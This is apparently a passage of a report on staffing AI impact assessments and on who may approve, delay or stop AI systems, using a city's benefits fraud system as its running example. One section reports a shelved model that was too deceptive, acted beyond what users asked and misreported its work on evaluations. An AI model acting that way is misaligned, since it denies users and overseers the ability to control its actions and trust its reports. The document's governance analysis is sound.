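B and C are less overloaded than A on average, even though linking tires whoever does it. This might be because linking helps the whole team. For example, an early call to the client can save the team from doing the work twice. Because B and C have the same average, comparing team averages can't show whether sharing the linking is better than giving it to one person. The comparison also can't rule out that teams with time to spare make more calls.

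The individual result is a better argument for sharing, because one member of team C is badly overloaded and splitting the linking work would reduce her load. The argument is still incomplete, because each extra person who does this work has to learn how the other groups talk. In a meta-analysis of boundary work by Leicht-Deobald and colleagues, the correlation with performance varied greatly between settings when ordinary members did the work, with an estimated 80% of values between about zero and 0.75. For leaders, the range was 0.12 to 0.66. Sharing the work among members may therefore help a lot in one team and hardly at all in another.

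Lund may not want to share it either. In the dissertation, team members who dealt with clients and looked for outside information got higher peer ratings for leadership and contribution. Their central place in the team's exchange of information explained the whole effect. Because the role helps her reputation, it may take a while for an overloaded boundary spanner to complain or for her colleagues to notice.

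#### Connecting people or carrying messages

Some ways of linking people are more tiring than others. In *The Strain of Spanning Structural Holes*, Lee, Quintane and colleagues (2024) compared employees who bring unconnected colleagues together with employees who keep them apart and deal with each separately. Their three studies included a total of 2,051 working adults in two countries.

The first study covered 1,536 employees of a South American university. The researchers recorded who emailed whom over five months, without reading the messages, and then surveyed the employees. They looked for cases in which one person emailed an employee, who emailed a third person within 24 hours, and counted the gap between the first and third people as closed if those two emailed each other within another 24 hours. Employees whose contacts more often did not email each other reported more burnout, but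 the correlation was only 0.11, which accounts for about 1% of the variation. Burnout correlated at 0.36 with hostile behavior toward others, such as taking out a bad mood on them.

In the second study, 242 US employees reported on a single day at work and, a day later, on their own abusive behavior. Both kinds of linking were associated with burnout when analyzed separately, but when analyzed together, keeping people apart was the only one that still predicted it. In the third study, 273 US employees imagined working with two colleagues in a newly merged company. On a seven-point scale, burnout averaged 4.75 among those told to keep the colleagues apart, 2.51 among those told to connect them, and 2.35 among those whose colleagues already knew each other.

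The experiment is good evidence that people find separation unpleasant to imagine, but a short writing task can't cause burnout, which normally takes months to develop. The effect at the university was real but small, and personality could explain some of it, since manipulative people may both keep colleagues apart and treat them badly.

As Lee and colleagues acknowledge, the email measure can't distinguish deliberately keeping people apart from simply carrying messages between them. This limitation is the most important detail for the city. If Lund passed every question from the lawyer to the data scientist and every answer back, her emails would look the same as those of someone who wanted to keep the two apart. She would also do much of the same tiring work, because she would have to understand and reword each message. Introducing the two and letting them talk directly would remove some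 of that work, so she could save her time for the conversations in which they misunderstand each other.

In an article for managers, Quintane, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Why Employees Who Work Across Silos Get Burned Out*, add that these employees often have little control over their collaborators' work. They suggest three remedies:

- Make the linking work part of a formal role. This matters in AI because practitioners who go beyond their formal jobs report burnout, as the review of 161 studies found.
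- Provide adequate resources and training.
- Check regularly for signs of burnout and deal with it early.

These suggestions are sensible, but the three studies tested the causes of burnout, not the remedies. Lee and colleagues also propose letting people step away from the role occasionally. For Lund, this could mean two weeks of ordinary benefits work after each large assessment, while somebody else takes the specialists' calls.

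### Belonging to several teams

If the city assesses 15 systems a year with a full team, its lawyer will often be on several teams at once. *Multiple Team Membership* (O'Leary, Mortensen and Woolley, 2009) presents a theoretical model of how this affects productivity and learning, separating the number of teams from their variety. In the model, being on more teams divides a person's attention, while greater variety among them exposes her to more ideas but takes more effort to follow.

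The model doesn't specify how many teams are too many for one person, but the fixed time each team takes is easy to estimate. Suppose each team meets for an hour every week, and the lawyer needs another half hour to remember where the case stood. If she has 16 hours a week for assessments, five teams would take 7.5 of them, almost half, before she started writing. Two teams would take only three hours, so she could finish each opinion sooner.

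A lawyer who sat in on the fraud assessment may recognize the same problem in a system that selects homes for inspection. For that reason, the city should probably give her two or three different systems at a time rather than keep her on one or spread her over six. Project leaders should also compare calendars, because a delay in one team's error test can push the lawyer's work into the week when another team needs her.

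Hours are a poor measure of some assessment work. A frontier developer's red team may spend its days posing as violent extremists to see whether a model will help them. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that playing such roles can cause a different kind of distress from reviewing disturbing content, and cite reports of guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts. They look for protective practices in other professions, including acting and conflict photography. A developer could have enough red-teamers to cover the hours and still need to limit how long each works on the worst material.

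### How stretched privacy teams are

The best recent workload figures cover privacy staff, who do many but far from all AI assessments. ISACA (2026), an association for professionals in IT governance, security and privacy, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals for its *State of Privacy 2026* report. The median privacy team had five people, down from eight in 2025. Among respondents, 47% said their teams' technical roles were understaffed, and 37% said the same of legal and compliance roles. Most (65%) found their jobs more stressful than five years earlier.

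The median fell so steeply, from eight to five, that the two surveys may have sampled different kinds of organizations. If the second survey reached more small organizations, the median would fall even if no one lost a job. But the budget answers are also consistent with staff cuts, since 43% of respondents said their privacy budget was too small and half expected it to shrink in the next year.

*Privacy Governance Report 2024*, an older survey by the IAPP, found that more than 80% of privacy teams had gained responsibilities beyond privacy and that 55% of privacy professionals worked in functions responsible for AI governance (Jones, Kanthasamy and colleagues, 2024). Among chief privacy officers, 69% had taken on AI governance. The report also described growing privacy teams and budgets, so in 2024 organizations may have been adding staff as they added duties. ISACA's figures suggest that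 by 2026 many had stopped adding staff, although the two associations surveyed different people.

Neither survey measured how many hours AI assessments take or how much of the work engineers, lawyers and caseworkers outside the privacy team do, so a city can't use a median of five to decide how many assessors it needs. The figures are more useful as a warning that the privacy officer it plans to give the FRIA to may already be behind.

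### Comparing the remedies

The queue model gives a rough idea of what each remedy would achieve. Suppose the privacy officer gets 4.75 requests a week and the average wait is four weeks:

| Remedy | Average time from arrival to completion | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Triage sends 0.75 requests a week elsewhere | 1 week | A wrong "no" sends a harmful system to the wrong place |
| Reused answers shorten each review by 10% | 1.2 weeks | An old answer may not fit the new system |
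| Half a day of extra help a week | 1.3 weeks | The helper needs training and checking |
| A second full-time reviewer | 0.3 weeks | Salary, and each reviewer is busy less than half the time |
| A cap on open requests | Still 4 weeks in total | Most requests wait outside the cap |
| A deputy during absences | No change in a normal week | The deputy's own work waits |

Triage should usually come first, because it costs little and saves the time of the specialists who are hardest to hire. Sending away one request in six cuts the average wait by three-quarters. But the city should send away only requests that need less review, because sending them to another overworked office would just move the queue there.

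Reusing answers is nearly as effective in this example. The lawyer's explanation of which groups equality law protects will be much the same for most benefits systems, so she shouldn't have to rewrite it each time. Error rates can't be reused in this way because they are specific to a system, its version and a set of applicants. The city could keep a library of reusable answers, each listed with its author, date and the conditions under which it holds. A colleague who copies an answer would have to confirm that those conditions still apply.

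A deputy doesn't speed up reviews in ordinary weeks, but is valuable when a reviewer who is almost fully booked takes time off. If 4.75 requests arrive each week and she takes two weeks off without cover, 9.5 requests pile up. She has spare time for only a quarter of a request a week, so she would need about 38 weeks to catch up. If four requests arrived each week, she would return to eight and catch up in eight weeks. A city that can't find a deputy should at least leave some spare time in its reviewer's schedule.

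A cap limits how many requests one person has open. At 4.75 arrivals a week, an average of 19 requests are unfinished, so with a cap of six, an average of about 14 would be waiting to be opened. The officer might work faster with fewer half-finished cases, but the model leaves out that effect. The bigger advantage is that her manager can see the line and decide which system goes first, or whether the city needs all of them. A cap works only if the systems in the line stay switched off while they wait. The team leader also has to defend the cap against impatient departments.

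Hiring more staff is the most expensive option but may still be necessary. The city should hire for whichever expertise runs out first, even if another department complains more. When it can't hire, it can train existing staff or bring in outside help. Of the privacy teams that ISACA surveyed, 48% were training interested colleagues from other fields and 36% were making more use of contractors or consultants. Training takes longer, but a caseworker who learns to assess systems will still be there next year, while a consultant may leave and take what she has learned about the city's data with her.

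None of these remedies helps much with role conflict. If the benefits office and the legal office give Lund opposite instructions, a faster queue makes the disagreement surface sooner but doesn't resolve it.

### Early signs of overload

The privacy officer can estimate how many weeks a new assessment request will take by dividing the number of open requests by the number completed each week. With ten open and five completed a week, a new request will take about two weeks. If the number of open requests rises to 20, a new one will take about four weeks, even though the requests finished so far still average two. The calculation takes less than a minute, and doing it every Monday can reveal a backlog early. By the time a department complains about a late assessment, the backlog may be months old.

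An overloaded assessor also copies text from other assessments, and some of it won't fit the system she is assessing. The fraud assessment might mention "students" because she took a paragraph from the assessment of a school system, or two assessments might list exactly the same error rate. Software can quickly find repeated passages across the city's assessments, but a person has to decide which are legitimate reuse. A repeated explanation of the law is usually fine, but a repeated description of how a delay affects a household is a reason to call the caseworker.

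Late specialist input is more serious because it takes away the time to respond. If the lawyer's answer arrives the day before the decision, the data team can't run the comparison she asks for, and her condition may end up as a footnote. The project leader should record when each question went out and when the first reply and the full answer came. A lawyer who used to reply within three days and now takes nine probably has too many cases, but she may be waiting for someone to explain the question. The leader should ask which it is before giving her a deputy.

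Overwork can change how people behave before it affects the quality of their work. If Lund, who is normally patient, starts snapping at the data scientist or stops asking the follow-up questions she is good at, her manager should check her workload before blaming her attitude. She may have spent the month relaying messages between two people who could have spoken directly.

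## Settling who decides and who can say no

Suppose the city's team advises rejecting the fraud system. The head of benefits can still start it on the planned date without breaking any rule, because the city only asked the team for advice. Even if the specialists did excellent work, 880 honest applicants a year will then wait six weeks for their money.

Advice can also come too late to matter. In the Dutch FRAIA pilots, almost all the systems already existed, and a manager who has paid for a system has reasons to keep it. The city can avoid both problems by settling its decision rights before the assessment starts, and preferably before it signs a contract. Decision rights are the written rules on who may approve, delay or stop a system.

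### Four rights

A department that says it "involved" the lawyer may have given her any of four rights:

| Right | What its holder can do | How a department could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| To be consulted | Give a view that the decision-maker must read before deciding | Ask her the day before the launch |
| To demand evidence | Require a test, a document or data, and keep the question open until it arrives | Send 400 pages that answer something else |
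| To delay | Put off the launch for a fixed time and a stated reason | Wait |
| To stop | Keep the system off until she agrees or somebody with written authority overrules her | Call the launch a "pilot" |

The right to stop a system is weak unless the person who holds it can also demand evidence. If the equality lawyer can block the system but can't require error rates by group, she can object only to what the benefits office chooses to show her. A ten-day delay is likewise useless if no new information arrives. The city's internal rules don't bind its supplier, so the contract has to specify which test results the supplier will hand over.

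Giving everyone a veto would cause a different problem by blocking more good systems. Suppose each of the seven experts in the city's directory has a 5% chance of wrongly blocking a good system, and their mistakes are unrelated. The chance that at least one blocks it is 30% (1 − 0.95⁷). With two veto holders, it is about 10%. More vetoes also catch more bad systems, so the right number depends on how much harm a bad one could do. The city can keep much of the benefit by giving a few people a veto that each can use only on specific grounds.

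### The city's rules in writing

Suppose the accountable official is a deputy city manager who doesn't run the benefits office. The rules could then fit in one table:

| Holder | Consulted on | May demand | May delay | May stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each specialist | Their own question and any rewording of their answer | Whatever the question depends on | No, but may ask the project leader to | No |
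| Project leader | Everything | Any answer and its evidence | Until the first eight answers are in | No |
| Data protection officer | The DPIA | Any record of how the city uses personal data | Up to 10 working days | No |
| The two lawyers | Questions 2, 3 and 8 | Wrong flags by group, terms of data use | Up to 10 working days | Yes, if the system is unlawful or a legal condition is unmet |
| Data scientist | Questions 4 and 5 | Test data, supplier's results | No | After launch, if results fall below an agreed limit |
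| Deputy city manager | Question 9 | Anything | Yes | Yes, and is the only person who can approve |

Before the launch, only the lawyers and the deputy city manager can stop the system. The lawyers can stop it because good results elsewhere can't outweigh a legal prohibition. The caseworker knows most about the harm, but she can't stop the system because the deputy city manager decides how much harm is acceptable. Her protection is that the deputy city manager has to read her answer in the caseworker's own words.

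A table leaves room for argument about what "stop" means, so the city should also write out the procedure. For the equality lawyer, it might read:

She stops the system with a written notice that names the legal rule or the unmet condition. The system, including any pilot on real applicants, stays off until she withdraws the notice. The city manager may overrule her only if a second law firm gives a written opinion that the system is lawful, and must send both opinions to the council's audit committee.

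It has to be a second firm because the lawyer's own deputy works for the first.

The rules also need to cover what happens when a reviewer misses a deadline. If silence counts as approval or refusal, a system can be approved or blocked just because a lawyer is overloaded or on holiday. A better default is to send the question to the lawyer's deputy after three working days, and to postpone the launch if the deputy doesn't answer either.

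#### When people still disagree

How an unresolved disagreement is handled should depend on its subject. Suppose the fraud investigator and the caseworker disagree about how many frauds the letters would catch. They have five working days to agree on what evidence would settle it, and the project leader then has ten to obtain it. If the evidence would take two years, as a full trial of the letters would, the deputy city manager decides within another ten working days whether to wait, refuse the system or run a limited trial. The whole process takes at most 25 working days.

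A disagreement about law goes to the second firm within the same ten days. A disagreement about values, such as how many honest applicants the city may delay to catch one fraud, can go straight to the deputy city manager, with both positions in the specialists' own words, because more evidence may not help. In every case, the system stays off until there is a decision, which gives the benefits office a reason to supply evidence quickly.

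#### After the launch

Someone also has to be able to switch off a running system. Iyer (2026), in *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams*, points out that a team can have plenty of warning signals but no role with the authority to act on them. The paper tests this on constructed scenarios rather than real teams, but it also cites Australia's Robodebt program, which treated an averaged estimate of benefit recipients' income as their actual income and raised about $1.76 billion in unlawful debts. In Iyer's analysis, such failures happen at the boundary between teams, when one group treats another group's estimate as fact.

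For the city, that boundary runs between the data team, which knows how uncertain a flag is, and the benefits office, which holds up payments because of the flag. The city could let the data scientist switch off the flags if fewer than three of a month's 83 or so turn out to be fraud. The usual number is ten, and it would fall below three by chance only about once in 500 months. She should be able to switch them off the same day without asking anyone, but only the deputy city manager should be able to switch them back on. A mistaken shutdown would let a few frauds through, which is less harmful than leaving applicants without rent money while a needed shutdown is delayed.

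### Data protection officers

Since 2018, the GDPR has given data protection officers a limited set of unusually well-protected rights. An organization must involve its officer in good time in everything that concerns personal data, provide the resources she needs, and let her report directly to the highest level of management. It may not tell her how to do her tasks, or dismiss or penalize her for doing them. Her role is limited to advising and monitoring, however, and the controller makes the decisions.

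A data protection officer may hold a second role only if it creates no conflict of interests. In February 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a conflict may exist when the other role involves deciding why and how the organization uses personal data. An officer who is also the chief financial officer, for example, could be reviewing her own decisions.

In 2023, 25 data protection authorities investigated how the role of data protection officer works in practice. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates these authorities, collected the findings in *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024). In the median country, about 46% of officers worked full time in the role, and 34% served several organizations. Many authorities found that officers had too few staff, and some worried about the lack of deputies. Several also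 worried that outside officers had too many clients to spend enough time on each.

Officers often held a second role, too. In seven countries, more than 20% of respondents said the officer belonged to the highest management, and 15 authorities reported likely conflicts of interest or risks to independence. On average across countries, more than a third of respondents said the officer also drafted or carried out DPIAs. Organizations assigned officers to monitor DPIAs less often than they assigned any other required task, with about 70% doing so in the median country and 31% in the lowest. Some officers may therefore be writing assessments that nobody independent checks.

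Direct access to management was also uneven. In four countries, at least 30% of respondents said the organization didn't expect the officer to report to the highest level. One authority noted that an officer may hesitate to criticize an employer that controls her budget, for fear of cuts.

The EDPB nevertheless called the results encouraging in its announcement. It reported that most officers have the means to do their job, receive no instructions on how to do it, and see their opinions followed quite well. That assessment is probably too favorable, because organizations themselves supplied 15,108 of the 17,490 responses (86%). The EU-wide figures also give every country equal weight, although one authority processed 10 answers and another 10,257.

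The city needs a data protection officer because it is a public authority. If its privacy officer holds that post and also writes the DPIA for the fraud system, she will be monitoring her own work. Someone in the benefits office should write it, with her advice. Giving her a veto to strengthen her position could make her one of the people who decide how the city uses data, which is close to the conflict the court described. Giving her the right to delay, and to meet with the city manager whenever she asks, is probably safer.

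### Effective challenge in banks

US banks use statistical models for decisions such as who gets a loan, and regulators have long asked them to have someone other than a model's developers question it. Guidance from 2011 made "effective challenge" a standard term for this. Reports on AI governance still cite that guidance, but the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

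The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the idea of effective challenge, in which objective experts critically evaluate a model's risk and bring about appropriate changes. These experts need enough expertise to find the problems, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organization to get changes made.

An assessment can fail if any one of these conditions is missing. The city's procurement lawyer has independence and standing but may know little about discrimination. A. Lund, the benefits policy officer who links the specialists, understands the system but works for the person who wants it. A new caseworker from another district office might be knowledgeable and independent, but the head of benefits could still ignore her. Standing, the third condition, is the easiest to overlook when choosing a team. Expertise can be checked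 on a CV and independence on an organization chart, but standing only becomes visible when someone objects.

The guidance also describes an option between approving a model and stopping it. Validation, the check that a model works as expected, generally comes before first use. If the bank urgently needs the model sooner, it should tell users about the limitations and consider restricting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. Similarly, the city could run the fraud system on a few hundred applications and keep paying the flagged applicants while it checks them. Such an exception should have an end date, or validation may never be completed.

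The 2026 version sets no enforceable standards, and banks will not face supervisory criticism solely for not following it, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the other regulators. The guidance is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing. *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, by the consultancy Management Solutions, describes it as less prescriptive than the 2011 framework but with the same core. The city's fraud system is probably the older statistical type that the guidance covers, so the three conditions are a reasonable test for it. However, the conditions are based on regulators' experience and industry feedback, not on a comparison of banks with and without effective challenge.

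### What frontier developers have written down

Many frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they identify and limit catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores 12 of them against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. For each company and criterion, it gives a percentage score, the passage it is based on, the reasoning and a suggested improvement.

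One of the four parts of the evaluation was risk governance, which covers decision-making, advice and challenge, audits, board oversight, risk culture and transparency. The median score was 20%, with Anthropic highest at 49% and Cohere lowest at 7%. The scores varied greatly between provisions:

| Provision | Across the 12 companies | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for deciding whether to go ahead | 10 scored at least 50% | 75%, shared by six companies |
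| Executive risk officer | Median 0% | Anthropic, 75% |
| Risk committee of managers | Median 0% | G42, 90% |
| Central function coordinating all AI risk management | Median 0% | Nvidia, 50% |
| Risk committee of the board | 9 scored 10% or less | OpenAI and Naver, 90% |
| Internal audit | 7 scored 0% | Microsoft, 50% |

Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company with the best provision from each of its peers would score 75%. This is good evidence that most of the missing provisions are practical, since at least one company has already committed to each, but it doesn't show that they would work well together. Governance had the largest gap between the median and the best available of any part of the evaluation, perhaps because companies can copy risk committees and audits from older industries but still have to invent ways to measure AI risk.

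No company had fully established a central risk function. Nvidia scored 50% because it described teams with authority to intervene but didn't specify their exact roles. Without a central function, one group may test for biological risks and another for cyberattacks while nobody is responsible for the overall risk. Similarly, the city's four specialists could each approve a system that they should jointly reject.

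The high scores for going ahead also need qualifying. Six companies described who makes the decision and on what basis, but across the frameworks it was often unclear who had a veto, and in most cases the chief executive kept a lot of discretion. OpenAI's framework is among the clearer ones. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and makes recommendations, but leadership can also decide without it. A board committee can demand reports and reverse a decision. In terms of the four rights, the advisory group can usually expect to be consulted, while the board committee can demand evidence and stop a release.

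The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has written. Scoring also requires judgment, and the criteria follow a 2025 proposal whose lead author worked on the evaluation. A low score therefore suggests that outsiders can't tell who decides, but it is weaker evidence that nobody inside the company knows.

#### What has changed since

Some of the frameworks have changed, and not always toward more restraint. While Stelling and colleagues were writing, Anthropic released a third version of its policy, which removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. A company can describe its risk officer's role well and still reduce the number of occasions on which that officer can say no.

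California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, though what counts as a violation is still unclear. A company that writes precise decision rights into its framework could therefore make it easier to prove that it broke them.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific about who should do what. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), divides responsibility for the most serious risks into four tasks. In the arrangement it recommends for large companies, a board committee or an independent body oversees risk management. The executives who run research or products own the risks that their work creates. Another executive, who must not run research or products, supports and monitors the process, including the risk assessments. A head of internal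 audit or someone in a similar role tells the board whether all of this is adequate.

Companies that sign must also give these people appropriate staff, money, computing power, and access to information and knowledge. That access comes close to a right to demand evidence. Computing power is just as necessary for a safety team, which can't finish its tests if product work always gets priority. But the commitment on responsibilities doesn't specify which of these people can stop a release.

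Companies can choose another way to comply with the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The European Commission's power to enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models, including by recalling a model, was due to start on 2 August 2026.

The code also calls for outside assurance where appropriate, which would be a bigger change for some developers than for others. In the evaluation by Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic scored 75% for external audits and OpenAI 50%, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each scored 10%. Even Anthropic limited its yearly outside review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An auditor could therefore confirm that a company followed its rules even if those rules let the chief executive overrule everyone else.

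### Who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model was too deceptive and went beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorized scope and whether it reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

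The case shows that alignment tests can stop a major release even when the developer has a lot to lose. The journalist Jackson (2026) notes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the news came a day before OpenAI's developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic.

It reveals much less about decision rights. These reports attribute the decision to OpenAI as a company, and Jain may have explained it in public without having made it. Under OpenAI's published framework, the leadership could have followed a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group or acted on its own, or the board committee could have reversed an earlier approval. Who decided matters for the next model, because if the leadership chose to stop, leaders under more financial pressure could choose otherwise, whereas a board committee that used its formal power would have set a precedent.

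Jackson calls the decision "seemingly unilateral" and argues that no private company should make it, because each has strong financial reasons to release its best model and its competitors may be less careful. Jackson argues that governments should assess models and decide which are safe enough. This would give the right to stop to someone outside the company, where commercial pressure is weaker. A regulator would still depend on the company for most of its evidence, so it would need the second of the four rights as much as the city's lawyer does. OpenAI also plans to build later versions on the same base model, so a single refusal would not be enough.

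### Raising a problem without authority

If nobody has a formal right to object, people have to object as individuals. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, studied technology workers whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention for ethics in companies organized around product launches, and to express it in the metrics those companies used to decide what to reward. Frequent reorganizations also broke up the relationships they relied on. As a result, people who raised ethical problems took a great personal risk, especially if they came from marginalized backgrounds.

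The study describes an earlier period, but the burnout reported in the 2026 review of responsible AI research suggests that this work is still hard on the people who do it. In the EDPB survey, between 0% and 4.35% of respondents in each country reported that a data protection officer had been dismissed or penalized for doing the job. These shares are low, but most of the answers came from the officers' employers.

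Some companies have improved their written protections for staff who report violations. Under Anthropic's framework, as Stelling and colleagues describe it, staff can report violations anonymously to the officer in charge of the policy and are promised protection from retaliation. Reports about that officer go to the board. G42, Microsoft and xAI also scored well on this, while most of the other companies committed to little or nothing. The EU code lists not retaliating against whistleblowers as one sign of a healthy risk culture.

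The city can copy the idea of letting specialists go around the person in charge. A specialist who thinks the deputy city manager has ignored her should be able to write to the council's audit committee. Decision rights also protect a specialist's reputation. A lawyer who has to stop a system by persuading, pleading and copying in senior people may come to be seen as difficult, which is less likely if a written rule makes stopping it part of her job.

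### Independence and closeness to the product

A person who can stop a system should not depend on its launch for a bonus or a promotion. But people with that independence usually work further from the product, which makes it harder for them to know what is going on.

In its bank guidance, the Federal Reserve asks for sufficient independence but considers the rigor of a review more important than the reviewers' place in the organization. The EU code instead recommends a clear separation, with a monitoring executive who has no responsibility for research or products. One possible reason for the difference is that bank supervisors can examine a bank's models themselves, while outsiders have had less access to frontier models. Neither document compares the results of the two arrangements, so a choice between them has to rely on reasoning.

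The choice is easier because the four rights can be divided among several people. People close to the system can have the rights to be consulted and to demand evidence, which depend on knowing what to ask. People further away can have the rights to delay and to stop, which depend on being able to resist pressure. In the city, the caseworker stays in the benefits office and sees how the flags affect people, while the equality lawyer works in the center and reports to the city's chief lawyer. The lawyer should have to talk to the caseworker and the data scientist before she stops the system, so that she doesn't block it over something they could have quickly explained.

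This division works only if information gets from one group to the other. If the caseworker has to send her concerns through the head of benefits, the lawyer's independence is of little use.

### Whether a veto makes teams hide problems

People may be less open with someone who can stop their project. A data scientist who notices that the system relies heavily on changes of address might mention it to an adviser, but not to one who could cancel a year of her work. On this view, the city would learn more if its lawyers had no veto.

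The concern is plausible. Tetlock and Mellers (2011) note in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter on intelligence analysts, that the kind of person people answer to can change both what they think and what they say they think. A team that expects a veto might look harder for problems, or it might word its reports more carefully. None of the evidence on AI assessments shows which happens more often.

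A simple calculation shows how much developers would have to hide before a veto did more harm than good. Suppose ten of the city's systems each have a serious problem. Without a veto, developers disclose nine of the problems, but managers act on only a third of the warnings, so the city fixes three. With a veto, the city acts on every warning, so it fixes more problems as long as developers still disclose more than three. If managers already act on two-thirds of warnings, the city fixes six without a veto, and the veto would do worse if developers disclosed fewer than six. The calculation leaves out mistaken vetoes and small problems, which developers might also stop mentioning.

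So a veto is most useful where managers tend to ignore advice, and the city can take several steps to discourage departments from hiding problems. If the grounds for stopping a system are few and public, a developer can tell that an odd variable is not one of them. The lawyer can hold an early meeting at which nothing anyone says leads to a stop, provided the team fixes the problem or reports it formally within a month. The right to evidence should cover raw test results as well as the team's summary, because a problem is harder to hide in data that someone else can reanalyze. If the city later finds that a department hid a serious problem, the deputy city manager should suspend the system for longer than an honest report would have delayed it.

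## Checking whether the assessment was any good

Suppose the deputy city manager has a finished assessment of the fraud system, with all nine questions answered and every signature in place. She can approve or stop the system, but she can't tell from the form whether the answers are right. Blijden and colleagues had the same problem with the ten Dutch assessments they evaluated. Participants in the FRAIA pilots said they valued the sessions, but that doesn't show whether they identified the main harm.

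She won't learn much by waiting, either. Suppose the city has assessed ten systems carelessly, and each has a 1% chance a year of doing serious harm. The chance that none of them does serious harm is 90% over one year (0.99¹⁰) and 61% over five years (0.99⁵⁰). The city could easily conclude that its careless assessments were fine.

A good assessment can also look wrong. If the caseworker warns that delays will make people miss rent payments, the city might pay flagged applicants while it checks them. Few would then miss rent, and her warning would look exaggerated. If the city rejects the system, nobody will find out what it would have done.

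A reviewer can test an assessment more directly by having a second team repeat it, planting flaws for the team to find, comparing its forecasts with outcomes, or tracing each answer to its author.

### Having a second team repeat the assessment

The second team gets the same system, documents and access as the first, but doesn't see the first team's answers. It writes its own list of harms, answers the same questions and makes a recommendation. Someone outside both teams then compares the results question by question, because two teams can reach the same recommendation for unrelated reasons.

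Two teams should get nearly the same number of wrong flags (question 4) and name the same protected groups (question 3). But they may reasonably disagree about whether the harm to 880 honest applicants is acceptable (question 9), as long as both explain why.

The overlap between the two lists of harms gives a rough estimate of how many harms both teams missed. Suppose the first team lists 20 harms, the second lists 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's harms. If it also found half of all harms, there are about 30 in total. The two teams listed 25 between them, so about five are probably missing.

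This estimate assumes that the teams searched independently and that every harm was equally easy to find. Two teams of privacy lawyers would list much the same harms, and their large overlap would wrongly suggest that little was missing. A reviewer looking for gaps should therefore choose a second team with somewhat different backgrounds.

#### How far ethics boards disagree

Research ethics boards, which review studies on people before they start, show how much competent panels can differ. The US health department's regulation *IRB membership* (2020, 45 CFR 46.107) requires each board to have at least five members with varying backgrounds, including at least one whose main concerns are scientific and one whose main concerns are not. British committees have up to 18 members, including experts and laypeople.

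For *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016) sent an identical application to 12 British ethics committees whose members didn't know about the exercise. The trial would compare two common ways of feeding premature babies around a blood transfusion and enroll babies unless their parents opted out. Nine committees raised concerns about the opt-out. Six accepted the researchers' replies, and three rejected the trial because they considered opt-out consent invalid.

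*Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) compared the minutes of those meetings with minutes from two other exercises, in which the committees couldn't question the researchers and knew that others were reviewing the same application.

| Application | Committees | Verdicts | Pairs of committees that differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding premature babies | 12 | 9 approved, 3 rejected | 41% |
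| Herbal medicine for urinary infections | 15 | 9 provisional, 6 unfavorable | 51% |
| Sleep boxes for newborns | 20 | 15 provisional, 5 unfavorable | 39% |

The last column is calculated from the verdicts and covers every possible pair of committees. If each committee had tossed a coin, about half of the pairs would have differed, so the verdicts on the herbal medicine were no more consistent than chance. This comparison is a little harsh, because none of the 15 committees was satisfied with the application as it stood. Even a provisional opinion comes with a list of changes the researchers must make.

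Their reasons differed even more. The committees raised 130 themes about the herbal medicine study, and only eight came up in more than half of the committees. On average, such widely shared themes made up 23% of what a committee raised, compared with 35% and 32% for the other two applications.

Some of this disagreement is about values, and a panel can't settle that by examining the case more closely. But values don't explain the differences reported in *Variability among institutional review boards' decisions* (2001), a study of 16 US boards that reviewed the same trial for patients with lung injuries. One board waived consent altogether, and five allowed consent by telephone. Only 3 of the 16 approved consent forms contained every basic element that federal regulations list.

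Mixed membership doesn't guarantee a consistent verdict, or even a complete check against a list. But none of these studies included a person reviewing alone, so they can't show whether mixed panels do better or worse than one reviewer. An AI assessment team also gathers much of its own evidence, while an ethics board mostly judges a written plan. Two AI teams might disagree more than two ethics boards because they tested the system on different data, or less because they can measure an error rate, while nobody can measure whether opt-out consent is valid.

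Having a second team repeat two of the city's 15 yearly assessments would take 160 person-hours, since a full assessment takes 80. A city with only one equality lawyer could swap assessments with another city. The main weakness is that agreement between the two teams doesn't prove the assessment is accurate, since both may have relied on the same faulty figures from the supplier.

### Planting flaws and counting them

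A reviewer outside the team copies the file for an older system and inserts, say, ten flaws across the four kinds of judgment. These might include an error rate based only on applications that the city had already checked, a repealed law cited as current, or a delay given as six weeks in one part of the file and three in another. The team knows that these exercises happen but not which file contains the flaws. The reviewer must withdraw the altered copy before anyone uses it for a real decision.

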